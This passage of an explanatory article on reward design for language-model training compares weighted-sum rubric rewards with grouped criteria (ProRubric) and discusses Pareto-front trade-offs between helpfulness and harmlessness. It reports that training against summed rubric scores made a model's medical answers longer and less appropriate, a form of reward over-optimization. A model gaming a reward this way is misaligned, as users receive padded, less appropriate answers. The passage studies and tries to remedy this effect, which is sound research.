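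To find out whether adding up the criteria was to blame, the team kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. One version sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. In another, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one overall score from 1 to 10. They also tried changes that kept the sum. These are the results for the 4B model:

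| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score, same wording | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference to appropriateness. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4, so the penalty mostly stopped the model from learning.

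Grouping helps because it changes how much each improvement raises the reward. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model independently meets them 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. With equal weights in a sum, raising any of these rates by 10 points increases the reward by the same amount. With grouping, raising the first from 90% to 100% increases the chance of meeting all three by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8 points, while raising the third from 20% to 30% increases it by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 points. Improving the criterion that the model usually misses therefore increases the reward most. In utility theory terms, grouping treats the criteria as complements.

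### How much of the damage comes from the sum?

The weighted sum lowered the 4B model's appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of those points, and using one overall score recovered 10.7. How the criteria were combined therefore seems to explain about a third of the loss.

Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the formula, because the judge's task changes too. With groups, the judge gives one verdict on several criteria at once, and with an overall score, it gives no separate verdicts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from different judgements.

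Part of the remaining loss comes from an incomplete rubric. When the team added one criterion requiring that the response answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2. Adding this criterion helped almost as much as grouping the existing ones. The comparison favours the new criterion, however, because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria and its weight was between a fifth and a half of the others' combined weight.

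The same study also allows a rough comparison between selecting responses and training against the reward. Fine-tuning the 4B model on a published set of responses, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, whereas reinforcement learning on the weighted sum lowered it to 26.0. Some of the improvement may come from the quality of the original responses rather than the selection, but the result shows that training on data selected by rubric score need not cause the collapse.

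Most of the damage from reinforcement learning also came early in training. In a repeat of the experiment, average appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end.

### ProRubric and its limits

ProRubric, the team's proposed remedy, also groups the criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same model that judged the results, forms the groups and rewrites each one as a paragraph describing what a good response achieves. It then adds a failure clause to each group, so that a response that delays urgent care, for example, gets no credit for that group. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication.

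ProRubric scored slightly higher than grouping with the original wording, but the 4B results don't show that all-or-nothing credit is necessary. A version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, compared with 36.8 for the all-or-nothing version. All-or-nothing grouping can also stall training, as a gate can. When the team merged all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of eight responses received identical rewards.

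The remedy is also incomplete, because the reward still adds up the groups. Responses averaged 3,000 characters before training, 11,700 after training with the weighted sum, and 9,800 after training with ProRubric. Appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's level.

The cost of a weighted sum varied by field. The team scored responses in four fields on the same four questions, including whether the response avoided repetition and irrelevant material. The table shows the change from the untrained 4B model:

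| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, so the wording mattered more than it did in medicine. The judges also disagreed about whether the science answers had become worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 99% of the pairs it didn't call a tie, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90%.

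Across seven benchmarks in these fields, the average score rose from 39.2 before training to 45.6 with the weighted sum and 46.9 with ProRubric. The sum therefore achieved most of the general improvement, even though it did serious harm in medicine. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many topics, the sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1.

All of these figures come from small models, single replies and automated judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but no physicians rated the trained models' answers. The size of the loss could differ for larger models or longer conversations.

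### What a weighted sum can offer users

Developers also use weighted sums to give users a choice of trade-offs, for example between helpfulness and harmlessness. They want to cover the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where any gain on one attribute requires a loss on another. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the front as the policies that, for some set of weights, maximise the weighted sum minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. This definition leaves out any outcome that no set of weights favours.

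Here is an invented example, with attribute scores from 0 to 10. The last column applies the utility function from the example of accuracy and clarity to helpfulness and harmlessness, with the scores divided by 10:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cautious answer | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 0.30 |

All three responses are on the Pareto front, and this user prefers the cautious answer, but no weighted sum selects it. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w for the full answer, 4.5 for the cautious one and 10(1 − w) for the refusal. For any w, at least one of the full answer and the refusal scores 5 or more.

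On a graph, the cautious answer lies below the straight line between the other two, so it is inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points and the area below and to the left of them. A weighted sum can select only points on the edge of this hull, so it cannot select the cautious answer.

The gap disappears if the scores are averages over a policy that chooses between responses at random. A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses half the time averages 5 on both attributes, which is higher than the cautious answer's 4.5. If a developer can mix responses in any proportion, the attainable averages form a convex set, and every point on its Pareto front maximises some weighted sum.

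But each user still receives a single response, and under the random policy its utility is always 0.30, while the cautious answer would have given 0.35. The average scores don't show this difference. Applying a curved transformation to the scores before adding them can rank the cautious answer first. For example, the sum of the square roots is 4.24 for the cautious answer and 3.16 for each of the other two.

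Changing the weights doesn't give users smooth control over the mixture either. With a weight of 51% on helpfulness, the best policy always gives the full answer, and with 49% it always refuses. At exactly 50%, every mixture of the two has the same weighted sum. Lee and colleagues cite a related 1997 result that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on the Pareto front.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the change more gradual. Suppose the starting model gives the three responses equally often and the penalty has a strength of 1. With equal weights, the best policy gives the full answer 38% of the time, the cautious answer 23% and the refusal 38%. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 60%, the figures become 74%, 16% and 10%. No choice of weights makes the cautious answer more common than 23% at this penalty strength.

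Older methods, including that of Zhou and colleagues, train a separate model for each set of weights, while recent ones often train a single model for all of them. Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and use the matching weighted sum as the reward. Their method, MAESTRO, trains most on the weights for which the model currently earns the lowest reward. With Llama 2 7B, training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for 11 separate models, and the single model's average scores were as good or better.

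In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. When the prompt specifies only helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it lists animals and recommends checking local laws and getting a licence. With harmlessness alone, it refuses. Equal weights produce a compromise here, but the main evaluation uses average scores, which can't show how often the model compromises and how often it switches between full answers and refusals.

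Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum is certain to cover the whole front only if policies can be mixed freely. They call free mixing "an idealization for any single parameterization", meaning that one model with a fixed set of parameters may not be able to reproduce every mixture.

The percentages in the prompt are also hard to interpret. They multiply the raw scores of separate reward models, whose ranges can differ, so they aren't swing weights.

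### What a richer formula costs

A more flexible formula has more constants to estimate. For HelpSteer2's five attributes, each with five levels, the numbers are:

| Formula | Constants |
|---|---|
| Linear weighted sum | 5 |
| Linear sum plus the product of each pair of attributes | 15 |
| Additive function with its own value for each level | 20 |
| Linear sum plus all possible products | 31 |
| Separate value for every combination of levels | 3,124 |

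With ArmoRM's 19 attributes, there are 171 pairs, and a formula with all possible products has 524,287 constants.

Estimating an interaction between attributes also takes more data than estimating a simple weight. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of ratings for long correct, short correct, long wrong and short wrong responses. The estimate of how much the value of length differs between correct and wrong responses has twice the standard error of the estimate of its average value, so estimating the difference as precisely as the average takes four times as many ratings.

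Real data are less balanced. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 rated responses, or about seven for each of the 3,125 possible combinations of scores. Because helpfulness and correctness nearly always rise together, many combinations probably don't occur at all. A flexible formula's values for those combinations would be guesses, and training might then lead the model toward them. A flexible formula could therefore do worse in training than a simple one fitted to the same data.

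The weights also become harder to interpret once the formula contains products. In a linear sum, a developer can ask whether one point of correctness is worth 1.8 points of coherence. With products, the answer depends on the levels of the other attributes. The multiplicative form is a compromise, because it allows interactions but, as Keeney pointed out, requires the same information from the decision maker as the additive form.

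Rubrics show that a formula can allow interactions without more weights. For the car accident, ProRubric replaced 32 weights with four, each the sum of the weights in its group. The criteria still have to be grouped, which ProRubric leaves to a language model. When the team used a different language model to write the groups, appropriateness fell only from 39.8 to 38.1 in a single run.

Asking the judge for one overall score requires no grouping or rewriting, and it did about as well as ProRubric in the medical experiment. But a single score doesn't show which criteria the response met or how much each one counted.
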